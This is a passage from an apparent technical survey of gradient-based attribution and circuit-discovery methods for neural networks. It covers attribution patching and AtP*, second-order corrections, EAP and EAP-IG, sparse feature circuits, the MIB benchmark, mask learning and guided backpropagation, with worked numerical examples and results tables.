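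To fix this, Kramár and colleagues computed the attention weights that each patched query or key would produce, and used the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, the estimate now starts from the true change of −0.498. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through later layers. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through one later layer, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true effect.

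GradDrop, their remedy, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. It adds up the absolute values of the $L$ estimates and divides by $L-1$, because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. In a 12-layer model, the estimate for the example neuron would be 1.00 when GradDrop blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, 0 when it blocks the neuron's own layer, and 0.01 for each of the other ten. The result is $1.10/11 = 0.10$, so the neuron no longer looks negligible, though the exact match with the true effect is a coincidence of these numbers.

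Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on the three worst neuron errors that GradDrop corrected in Pythia-12B. For two of the neurons, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if most of it cancelled. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

They called the method with both fixes AtP\* and tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, the model had to name the country of Barcelona or Beijing. They measured how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching did better than every alternative without gradients, including patching components in random order and patching them in groups. It was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text, so it did not depend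 on a carefully matched pair.

The fixes further reduced false negatives. Kramár and colleagues showed this mainly in graphs, where the attention fix accounted for most of the improvement among attention components on the city prompts. GradDrop's benefit did not always justify its extra backward passes. GradDrop also helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to differ between prompts. They recommended both fixes for a single pair of prompts, the attention fix alone for attention components over many prompts, and the plain estimate for neurons over many prompts.

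Zhang and Wang later measured the gain on attention heads in Pythia-410M, where AtP\* lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.9%. However, they had to write their own version of the method, which may differ from the original. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, and they list AtP\* as needing no more compute than plain attribution patching. The original GradDrop blocks gradients through whole layers, one at a time, and needs a backward pass for each.

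### A bound on what remains hidden

Even with both fixes, an important component can receive a low score. Kramár and colleagues therefore estimated how large a missed effect could be. They set aside the 1,024 components with the highest scores and repeatedly patched random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compared the average effect of the subsets that contained it with the average effect of those that did not. If effects add up, the difference estimates the effect of patching that component alone.

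They then chose a threshold $\theta$ and tested, for each component, the hypothesis that its true effect was at least $\theta$. The smallest $\theta$ for which the test rejects this hypothesis for every component is an upper bound on the missed effects, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%. More samples can tighten the bound. With many prompt pairs, the check took much less compute than patching all 1,024 top components on every pair.

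The bound relies on effects roughly adding up. Where components interact, the estimate for a component is off by the sum of its interactions with the others, multiplied by the probability of including a component in a subset, so smaller subsets reduce the bias. The bound also covers only the effect of patching a component alone. In the earlier example of two heads that can each supply the name, corrupting either one alone has no effect, so zero is the correct estimate for both by this standard.

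### The second-order correction

Kramár and colleagues assessed how well attribution patching ranks components, not how close its estimates are to the true effects. Zhang and Wang studied the size of the errors. Write $\delta$ for the change in the activation, and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation, taken where the patch starts. Taylor's theorem gives

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\nabla M \cdot \delta}_{\hat\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

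The first term is the attribution-patching estimate. The second measures how much the slope changes along the patch, and $\Phi$ collects everything of higher order. Adding the second term to the estimate corrects it. Dividing its size by that of the estimate gives a reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. A score near 0 suggests the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means the missing term is about as large as the estimate.

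For $M(a) = a + a^2$, a patch that moves $a$ from 0 to 1 has a true effect of $M(1) - M(0) = 2$. The slope is $1 + 2a$, or 1 at the start, so the first-order estimate is 1. The second derivative is 2, so the missing term is $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 \cdot 1^2 = 1$. The reliability score is therefore 1, and the corrected estimate is $1 + 1 = 2$, which is exact because this function has no higher-order terms. Moving $a$ from 1 to 0 has a true effect of −2, but the slope at the start is 3, so the estimate is −3. The first-order estimate can understate the effect's size in one direction and overstate it in the other, so it matters which run a researcher uses to compute the gradient.

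The matrix $H$ can be enormous, but the correction uses only the product $H\delta$. Backpropagation can compute this Hessian-vector product without building $H$, by differentiating the number $\nabla M \cdot \delta$. The whole calculation takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass.

Zhang and Wang concluded that the dominant error comes from the downstream network's response, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. This must be true of the attention heads they tested, because they patched each head's output, which enters the residual stream through a linear map.

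For neurons, the evidence is less convincing. Zhang and Wang compared the second derivative of $M$ with that of the neuron's own activation function $f$ and found almost no correlation (0.04). A correction of $\tfrac12 f''(z)\,\delta^2$, where $z$ is the neuron's input, gave errors above 750%. But the formula as they state it omits a factor required by the chain rule, the rate at which $M$ responds to the neuron's output. Their other results suggest that the activation function matters a great deal. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% when they patched the activation function's input but only 6.2% when they patched its output, although the downstream network is the same in both cases.

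### When one step overshoots

The correction can make an estimate worse if the higher-order terms are large. Let $M(a) = a + a^2 - a^3$, again with $a$ moving from 0 to 1. The true effect and the first-order estimate are both 1, but the correction adds 1, giving an estimate of 2.

Zhang and Wang deal with this by dividing the patch into $K$ equal steps and computing a new slope and correction at the start of each. In this example, two steps give 1.25 and five steps give 1.04. The error is exactly $1/K^2$, and their general bound shrinks at the same rate.

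They tested the correction on models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure takes the five components with the largest true effects and divides the average error of their estimates by the range of the true effects. These are some of the results, with integrated gradients applied to each head separately for comparison:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
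|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | too expensive |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |

In GPT-2 Small, the five-step correction removed most of the error. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. Five steps brought it back down, but only to slightly below the error of the uncorrected estimate. The correction also helped little with factual recall, both on Gemma-2-2B and on larger models.

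The errors in the last two rows are surprisingly large. By completeness, integrated gradients along one head's path should equal the true patching effect with enough points. In Pythia-410M, however, the error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. Since adding points did not reduce the error, it probably has another source, such as a mismatch between the measured effects and the path the estimates follow.

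Zhang and Wang's comparison also included GIM, which modifies the backward pass. Whether GIM looks better than plain attribution patching can depend on which components the measure counts. GIM was significantly worse on 12 of 13 tasks by the measure in the table, but in a separate test over all the attention heads of Pythia-410M, it reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%.

On the IOI task, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small (L4H11) had a true effect of 0.765 and ranked 7th of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who examined only the top 20 heads would have missed it. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was $(0.404 - 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32$, far above the 0.3 at which Zhang and Wang recommend a closer look. Such cases were rare on this task. The uncorrected estimates identified 95% of the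 top 20 heads, and the correction barely changed how closely the full estimated ranking matched the true one.

The reliability score is a sensitive but not precise warning of bad estimates. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. The score contains the same second-order term as the one-step correction, so a researcher who has computed the score for every component already has every one-step correction. In practice, the score is useful for deciding which components need several steps or a real patch.

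Zhang and Wang say that two backward passes can compute the correction for all components of a prompt together, whereas integrated gradients for each head of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 days on one processor. But if this means changing all components at once, the product $H\delta$ also contains their interactions, which are not part of the effect of patching one component alone.

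### Learning from a few real patches

Another way to reduce the error is to run some of the patches and use the errors they reveal to correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) call this Guided-AP in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. Two of them also developed the second-order correction, so the paper is not an independent check on it.

On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. Guided-AP patches a small sample of components from across the range of estimated effects, finds the median error, and adds it to every estimate it has not checked. If the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, each unchecked estimate rises by 0.03, so the one large error doesn't skew the correction. The method uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

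Zhang and colleagues tried this on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 real patches per layer. The average error was 17% lower on IOI, 20% lower on subject-verb agreement and 26% lower on factual completion than when they spent the same computing time only on patching the components with the largest estimates. The sample had to be representative. The error on IOI nearly doubled when they instead used the median error of the components with the largest estimates.

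Both approaches found almost all of the ten most important neurons, so Guided-AP offers little when only a shortlist is needed. It is more useful for accurately estimating the effect sizes of thousands of neurons.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the errors in the estimates for attention heads on some prompts of a task, then used them to correct each head's average estimate on new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. They attribute this failure to selection bias, because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors there may not be typical.

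All these corrections improve estimates of the effect of patching each component alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that accurate estimates of individual effects do not guarantee that a circuit built from those components is faithful when a researcher intervenes on all of them together.

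## Integrated gradients in circuit discovery

A circuit has to specify which connections between components matter, as well as which heads are important. Each head takes input from many earlier components, so researchers score the connections, called edges, as well as the components. The first gradient method for edges used one slope per edge and had the same weakness under saturation as gradient times input. Researchers addressed this by averaging the gradient along a path, a technique that also came from the earlier saliency work.

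### Edge attribution patching and ACDC

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) counted 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. The count is high because every head and MLP layer can feed every later one, and each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values.

ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), an earlier method, tests edges one by one, using a forward pass for each. It replaces an edge's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt and removes the edge if the output barely changes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) instead uses attribution patching to estimate the effects of all edges at once.

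Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), relies on the fact that a component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components. Let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be the outputs of component $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, let $x_v$ be the input of a later component $v$, and let $L$ be a loss that rises as the answer gets worse. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

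The first factor depends only on the sender and the second only on the receiver. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute every factor, so scoring each edge takes only one more dot product. The edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks with circuits that people had already worked out by hand. The tasks were indirect-object identification (IOI); Greater-Than, in which a model reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and must supply a later year; and completing Python docstrings. At every threshold, the researchers recorded the share of known edges each method recovered and the share of other edges it wrongly included. EAP had the best trade-off on two tasks, and one version of ACDC had the best on the third.

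The gain in speed is clearer than the gain in accuracy. ACDC tests edges one by one, which takes about one forward pass per edge, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. That is far more than three passes, though it is slower growth than the exponential rate Syed and colleagues report.

EAP succeeded even though its estimates of effects were inaccurate. On the docstring task, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects and overstated those effects about twofold on average. For the worst outlier, the effect levelled off as the edge moved towards its corrupted value, so the estimate based on the initial slope was too large. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone.

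Syed and colleagues acknowledged that circuits found by hand are imperfect and exist only for tasks that people already understand. If poor estimates can match such a circuit well, matching it may not be a good test.

### Why overlap is a worse criterion than faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues tested circuits by intervention instead. They ran the model on the clean prompt but gave every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. If the circuit really carries out the behaviour, the answer should stay the same. Let $b$ and $b'$ be the whole model's performance on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ its performance when only the circuit is intact. Faithfulness is then

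$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

which is 1 if the circuit performs as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than the corrupted run.

A circuit can overlap heavily with a known one and still fail the faithfulness test. For IOI, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components found by hand had a faithfulness of 0%. For Greater-Than, the figure was 51%.

Overlap counts every part equally, although a single missing edge can disable a circuit. One task was subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". EAP missed the edge from the word embeddings to the first MLP layer, which is essential for this task, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Yet at around 250 edges, they overlapped more with the circuits from real activation patching than the improved method's circuits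 did.

The overlap between two circuits also doesn't show whether each works equally well on the other's task. Hanna and colleagues found one circuit for naming a capital's country and another for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" leads to "gems"). The two shared 58% of their combined components. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86), mainly because faithfulness is easy to predict when overlap is very low or very high.

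A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still misdescribe the model if it leaves out components that work against the correct answer. Hanna and colleagues tried to avoid this by selecting edges by absolute score, so that edges hurting performance could be included too. They also built each circuit backwards from the output, at each step adding the highest-scoring edge into a component already included, because taking the top edges overall often left components with no outgoing edges.

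### EAP-IG and the saturation example

The EAP formula is almost identical to gradient times input with a baseline, which researchers had used to score the words of a prompt. Hanna and colleagues recognized this and borrowed the established remedy. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ points between the two prompts. If $e$ and $e'$ are the word embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, an edge's score is

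$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')}$$

The method runs the model on blends of the two prompts' embeddings, starting near the corrupted prompt and ending at the clean one. Embeddings can be blended because, unlike words, they are vectors. With $m = 1$, the only point is the clean prompt, and the method reduces to EAP.

A single activation $a$ shows what the average adds. Suppose the metric is the sigmoid $\sigma(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends, and $a$ is −4 on the corrupted prompt and 4 on the clean one. The true effect is $\sigma(4) - \sigma(-4) = 0.982 - 0.018 = 0.964$. The slopes along the way are:

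| Activation | −4 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the metric | 0.01766 | 0.04518 | 0.19661 | 0.19661 | 0.04518 | 0.01766 |

EAP multiplies the distance by the slope at one end, which gives $8 \times 0.01766 = 0.141$, about a seventh of the true effect. If we instead divide the path into four equal parts and average the slopes at their midpoints (−3, −1, 1 and 3), we get 0.1209, and the estimate is $8 \times 0.1209 = 0.967$. The EAP-IG formula uses slightly different points and gives 0.957 with five steps.

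Averaging gradients along the path also allows a more general loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which suits any task because it measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the normal ones. On the clean run, the two sets of predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. EAP would therefore score every edge as zero, but EAP-IG also takes gradients at blended prompts, where they are not zero.

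Unlike in the example, blending the embeddings in a language model changes every activation at once, and usually not in a straight line. Activation patching changes one edge and leaves the rest of the run clean, so EAP-IG would not converge on the patching effect of each edge even with infinitely many steps. Completeness holds for the embeddings, but not for scores that multiply an internal difference by an average gradient taken along another path.

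This fits what Hanna and colleagues measured. EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with real patching. But its scores correlated better with the real effects (above 0.8 on every task), and it was better at identifying the top 50 or so edges.

EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks in GPT-2 Small. The advantage was about 0.1 for small circuits on Greater-Than, at least 0.2 on naming countries, and largest on subject-verb agreement and naming categories. On IOI, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real activation patching quickly exceeded 0.8. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again did better wherever the two gradient methods differed.

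Three steps worked about as well as fifty, and Hanna and colleagues used five to be safe. They also tried averaging two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG beat this average only on subject-verb agreement. In the sigmoid example, the two-gradient average would still give 0.141, because the curve is equally flat at both ends. The two-gradient average's success in the experiments suggests that saturation at both ends is uncommon on these tasks. The experiments are good evidence for using more than one gradient, but weaker evidence for integrating along the full path.

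### Sparse feature circuits

A head or a neuron often takes part in many unrelated behaviours, so finding an important one may not explain much. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders instead. An autoencoder rewrites an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where each $v_i$ is a learned direction, $f_i$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Only a few $f_i$ differ from zero on a given input. The researchers treated every feature and every error term as a node of the model, Pythia-70M, and scored the nodes with integrated gradients:

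$$(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}$$

Here $M$ is the metric, $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the node's value on the other prompt, and $\alpha$ takes $N = 10$ evenly spaced values. The published formula leaves out the factor $1/N$ needed for an average. Unlike EAP-IG, this version varies one node and keeps everything before it clean, so with enough values of $\alpha$ it equals the true patching effect. However, nodes in successive layers need separate runs. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most features, but it underestimated the effects of nodes in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream.

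Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement in four sentence structures, including "The athlete that the managers like", where another noun stands between the subject and its verb. Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. Removing a few of the feature nodes destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

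The comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are. The circuits include error terms, each a whole vector rather than a single number, and removing the residual stream error terms severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards, because early features respond to particular words that may not occur in the test sentences.

A circuit cut down to 86 nodes was small enough to read in detail. It had features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural, features that detect the start of the intervening clause, and features that promote the matching verb form. But its faithfulness was only 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

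A second experiment put the circuits to practical use. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. They found a circuit of 67 features behind its decisions, read examples of the text that activates each one, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. They then switched those 55 off. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy was as follows:

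| | Predicts profession | Predicts gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy among male and female professors and nurses. The repair worked nearly as well as training on balanced data, though it used no labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Removing 55 neurons was much less effective (75.5% accuracy for profession), even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose them.

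Saliency maps had failed at the similar task of revealing a misleading signal that nobody already suspected. Here, people could interpret the features, and switching them off tested whether the classifier had relied on them. However, the researchers who judged the features had planted the bias themselves, and gender is easy to recognize in text, so someone who did not know what to look for might do worse.

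### The MIB benchmark

By 2025, researchers had proposed many methods for finding circuits and tested them in different ways. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) set up a common benchmark with four tasks and four language models. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about a colour named in the prompt, and school science questions (ARC).

The benchmark evaluates circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

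$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR measures how strongly circuits promote the correct answer, so higher is better. CMD measures the distance from the full model's behaviour, so zero is best. If the circuits produced twice the full model's logit difference at every size, CPR would be 2, which looks excellent, but CMD would be 1, because the circuits behave quite differently from the model.

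These are some of the CMD results. They include two versions of EAP-IG, one that interpolates embeddings and one that interpolates activations, as Marks and colleagues did. Uniform gradient sampling learns which edges to keep.

| CMD (lower is better) | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Llama-3.1, IOI | Qwen-2.5, colours | Llama-3.1, colours | Llama-3.1, harder ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
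| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – | – |

Mueller and colleagues concluded that EAP-IG with blended embeddings performs best on average by both scores. On CMD, its lead over plain EAP is small, with published scores averaging 0.068 for EAP-IG and 0.075 for EAP over all eleven combinations of model and task. Without IOI in Qwen-2.5, EAP would be slightly ahead.

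Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2, although it measures the effects that EAP only estimates. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also suggested that, more fundamentally, the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing thousands together. A better estimate of single-edge effects may therefore not produce a better circuit.

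The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. On this model, a score of 1 means a method ranks every true edge above every other edge. EAP-IG with blended activations scored highest at 0.81, while EAP scored 0.73 and EAP-IG with blended embeddings scored 0.71. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than random.

Later entries improved on these baselines. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable.

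### Learning which parts to keep

Gradient attribution scores each edge as if the others stayed in place. If either of two heads can supply the name in an IOI prompt, both may score near zero, even though the circuit needs at least one of them. Mask learning avoids this problem by removing many parts at once. It gives each part a number between 0 (replaced by its corrupted value) and 1 (kept), then uses gradient descent to adjust the numbers so that the output stays the same with as few parts as possible.

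Edge pruning applies this to edges, and it is slow. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, used EAP to discard clearly unimportant edges first and then pruned the rest. They compared the three approaches on IOI in GPT-2 Small, with about 94% of edges removed:

| | Logit difference of the circuit | Running time |
|---|---|---|
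| EAP | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Edge pruning | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
| EAP, then edge pruning | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

The hybrid kept all four heads that stop the model from repeating the subject's name. EAP alone lost some of them when removing this many edges, because each has a low score on its own. Gu and colleagues tested one task in one small model and did not include EAP-IG, so their results do not show whether averaging gradients would have kept those heads.

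Mask learning usually needs a separate training run for every circuit size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, proposed a way to learn all sizes together, as nested sets like Russian dolls. Every component has a score $s_i$. At each training step, the method draws a random budget $k$ and sets the masks to

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$$

where the constant $c_k$ makes the masks add up to $k$. It then runs the partly corrupted model and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. A larger budget raises every mask, so whatever belongs to a small circuit also belongs to the larger ones.

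The method is closely related to integrated gradients. All scores start at zero, so every component begins with the same mask, and each budget corresponds to one point on a path between the corrupted and clean activations. Arora and colleagues proved that the first training step, averaged over budgets, yields a weighted form of integrated gradients. In later steps, each score's update can depend on the other scores, which is not possible with integrated gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem on complete and linear attributions does not apply to the trained scores, because only their order is meaningful.

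Arora and colleagues report an average CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1, so 5.6 means that the circuits favour the correct answer far more strongly than the model does, presumably because they leave out parts that oppose that answer. The method is therefore very good at finding what promotes an answer, but a high CPR is not evidence that a circuit reproduces the model.

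The researchers themselves criticize CPR because very high values at some circuit sizes can hide failures at others, and because large circuits dominate the score. They propose another measure, compactness, which records how often the circuit prefers the correct answer and gives more weight to small circuits. By this measure, their method beat integrated gradients for some kinds of component and came a close second for others, so integrated gradients remains competitive where small circuits matter most.

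Researchers face the same choice between gradients and learned scores when they study weights instead of activations. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into a sum of components, only a few of which should matter for any one input. Early work used gradient attributions to decide which ones mattered. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced them with a learned causal importance function. A gradient taken with every component present can miss important components for the same reasons it can miss important edges, including saturation and components that can substitute for one another. Arora and colleagues see a natural extension of their own method in a similar function that would predict scores for each new input.

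In their own experiment on weights, learned scores isolated a behaviour much better than a variant of integrated gradients did. They looked for the changes that make a tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B refuse harmful requests, by returning 1% of its weights to their values before tuning. Most refusals disappeared whichever method chose the weights. But the model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 74.7 to 47.5 with the gradient method and only to 71.7 with the learned scores.

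### What the corrupted prompt settles

A matched corrupted prompt avoids much of the difficulty with black-image baselines because it is a real input and differs from the clean prompt only in the detail under study. Adding the same constant to an activation on both prompts doesn't change the scores, because they depend only on the difference between the two activations.

In the benchmark, EAP's results depended on the choice of baseline. On IOI in GPT-2, it did much better with corrupted prompts (a CMD of 0.03) than with each activation's average over many prompts (0.29). However, the evaluation also used corrupted prompts, which favours circuits found the same way. In the model with a known circuit, the average did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73).

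Researchers still have to choose the corrupted prompt, and the choice partly defines the task. In IOI, Nanda swapped the names, so the corrupted prompt calls for the opposite answer. Hanna and colleagues used a third name ("Sally gave a bottle of milk to"), which leaves the model undecided between John and Mary. Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing a name with a random one changes the task from producing the right name to preferring it over a random name.

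The choice also affects the scale of faithfulness. With the third name, the logit difference in GPT-2 Small is 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so a circuit with no preference for either name scores about 0. On the task of naming a capital's country, the corrupted prompt contains another capital, and the two values are 6.12 and −6.72. A circuit with no preference for either country then scores

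$$\frac{0 - (-6.72)}{6.12 - (-6.72)} = 0.52$$

A circuit can therefore achieve half of the available faithfulness without any information about the answer. A faithfulness score of 0.6 corresponds to 60% of the clean logit difference on IOI, but only 16% on the country task. Faithfulness can rank methods on one task, but comparing its values between tasks is risky.

The path between the prompts has another old problem. The vector halfway between the embeddings of "John" and "Sally" doesn't represent any word, and the model may respond to it in ways it never would to text. Some behaviours also have no matched prompt to use as a baseline. In the experiment with biographies, Marks and colleagues used zero as the baseline for each feature. This is easier to defend than using a black image, since a sparse feature is zero most of the time, but zero is still a conventional choice.

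Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, propose a way to find circuits without corrupted prompts, because different corrupted prompts for the same task can produce different circuits. They compute gradients with respect to the weights for several paraphrases of a prompt, look for directions that the gradients share, and rank components by how much they contribute to those directions. On twelve tasks in two small models, they report results comparable to or better than EAP and its variants. But they evaluate the rankings by replacing the chosen components' activations with activations from corrupted prompts, so the scores still depend on those prompts.

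## Modified backward passes, from guided backpropagation to relevance patching

Guided backpropagation changes the rules of backpropagation, and its maps barely change when a network's upper layers are randomized. Some newer methods for finding circuits also change the rules. Relevance patching (RelP), for example, keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Any objection to changing the rules in itself would therefore apply to RelP as much as to guided backpropagation.

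Under one proposed criterion, a modified backward rule is acceptable if its scores predict the effects of interventions and it is exact for a stated local model, meaning a simpler function that matches the network on the given input.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a random network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer that computes the class scores. Let $y$ be a patch of the image, $w_i$ the weights of filter $i$, and $v_i$ the weight that connects the filter's response at that patch to the chosen class. The signals that reach the patch are

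$$\text{gradient: } \sum_{i:\,w_i\cdot y>0} v_i\,w_i \qquad\qquad \text{guided backpropagation: } \sum_{i:\,w_i\cdot y>0} \max(0, v_i)\,w_i$$

Both sums include only the filters that respond to the patch, and those filters tend to resemble it. If the filter weights are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, the average of $w_i$ over all filters, counting those that do not respond as zero, is $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$, a copy of the patch up to scale. In the gradient, positive and negative values of $v_i$ cancel this common part and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative values, so the common part remains and the result looks like the patch.

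For example, take the two-pixel patch (1, 0) and four filters that respond to it, two with weights (1, 1) and two with weights (1, −1):

| | Weights $v_i$ of the four filters | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1, −2, 1, −1 | (−1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Class B | −1, 1, −2, 1 | (−1, 1) | (2, 0) |

The gradient differs between the classes. Guided backpropagation returns the patch, doubled, for both.

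Nie and colleagues proved that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximates the whole image, whichever class it is meant to explain. Around 1,000 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, are enough to keep the estimation error below 0.1. The deconvnet produces noise in the same network because it also includes filters that do not respond to a given image patch, and the average over all filters is zero. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, makes the deconvnet behave much like guided backpropagation.

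The analysis extends to deep random networks, so it can explain why the map of the bone-age X-ray survived when every weight was randomized. It does not carry over directly to trained networks, because their weights are not independent random numbers. In a trained VGG-16, however, Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave almost the same map of a tabby cat for several randomly chosen classes, while the plain gradient changed greatly. Trained filters may ignore some patches entirely, which would then be missing from the map. This could be why Yona and Greenfeld found that a trained network's map covered only the photograph that mattered.

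### How the upper layers drop out

Sixt and colleagues traced the loss of information about later layers to the matrix product that a backward pass computes, with one matrix per layer. Under many modified rules, this product converges to a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of the same vector. Each column is the map for one output, so all outputs receive the same map up to a scale factor, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference.

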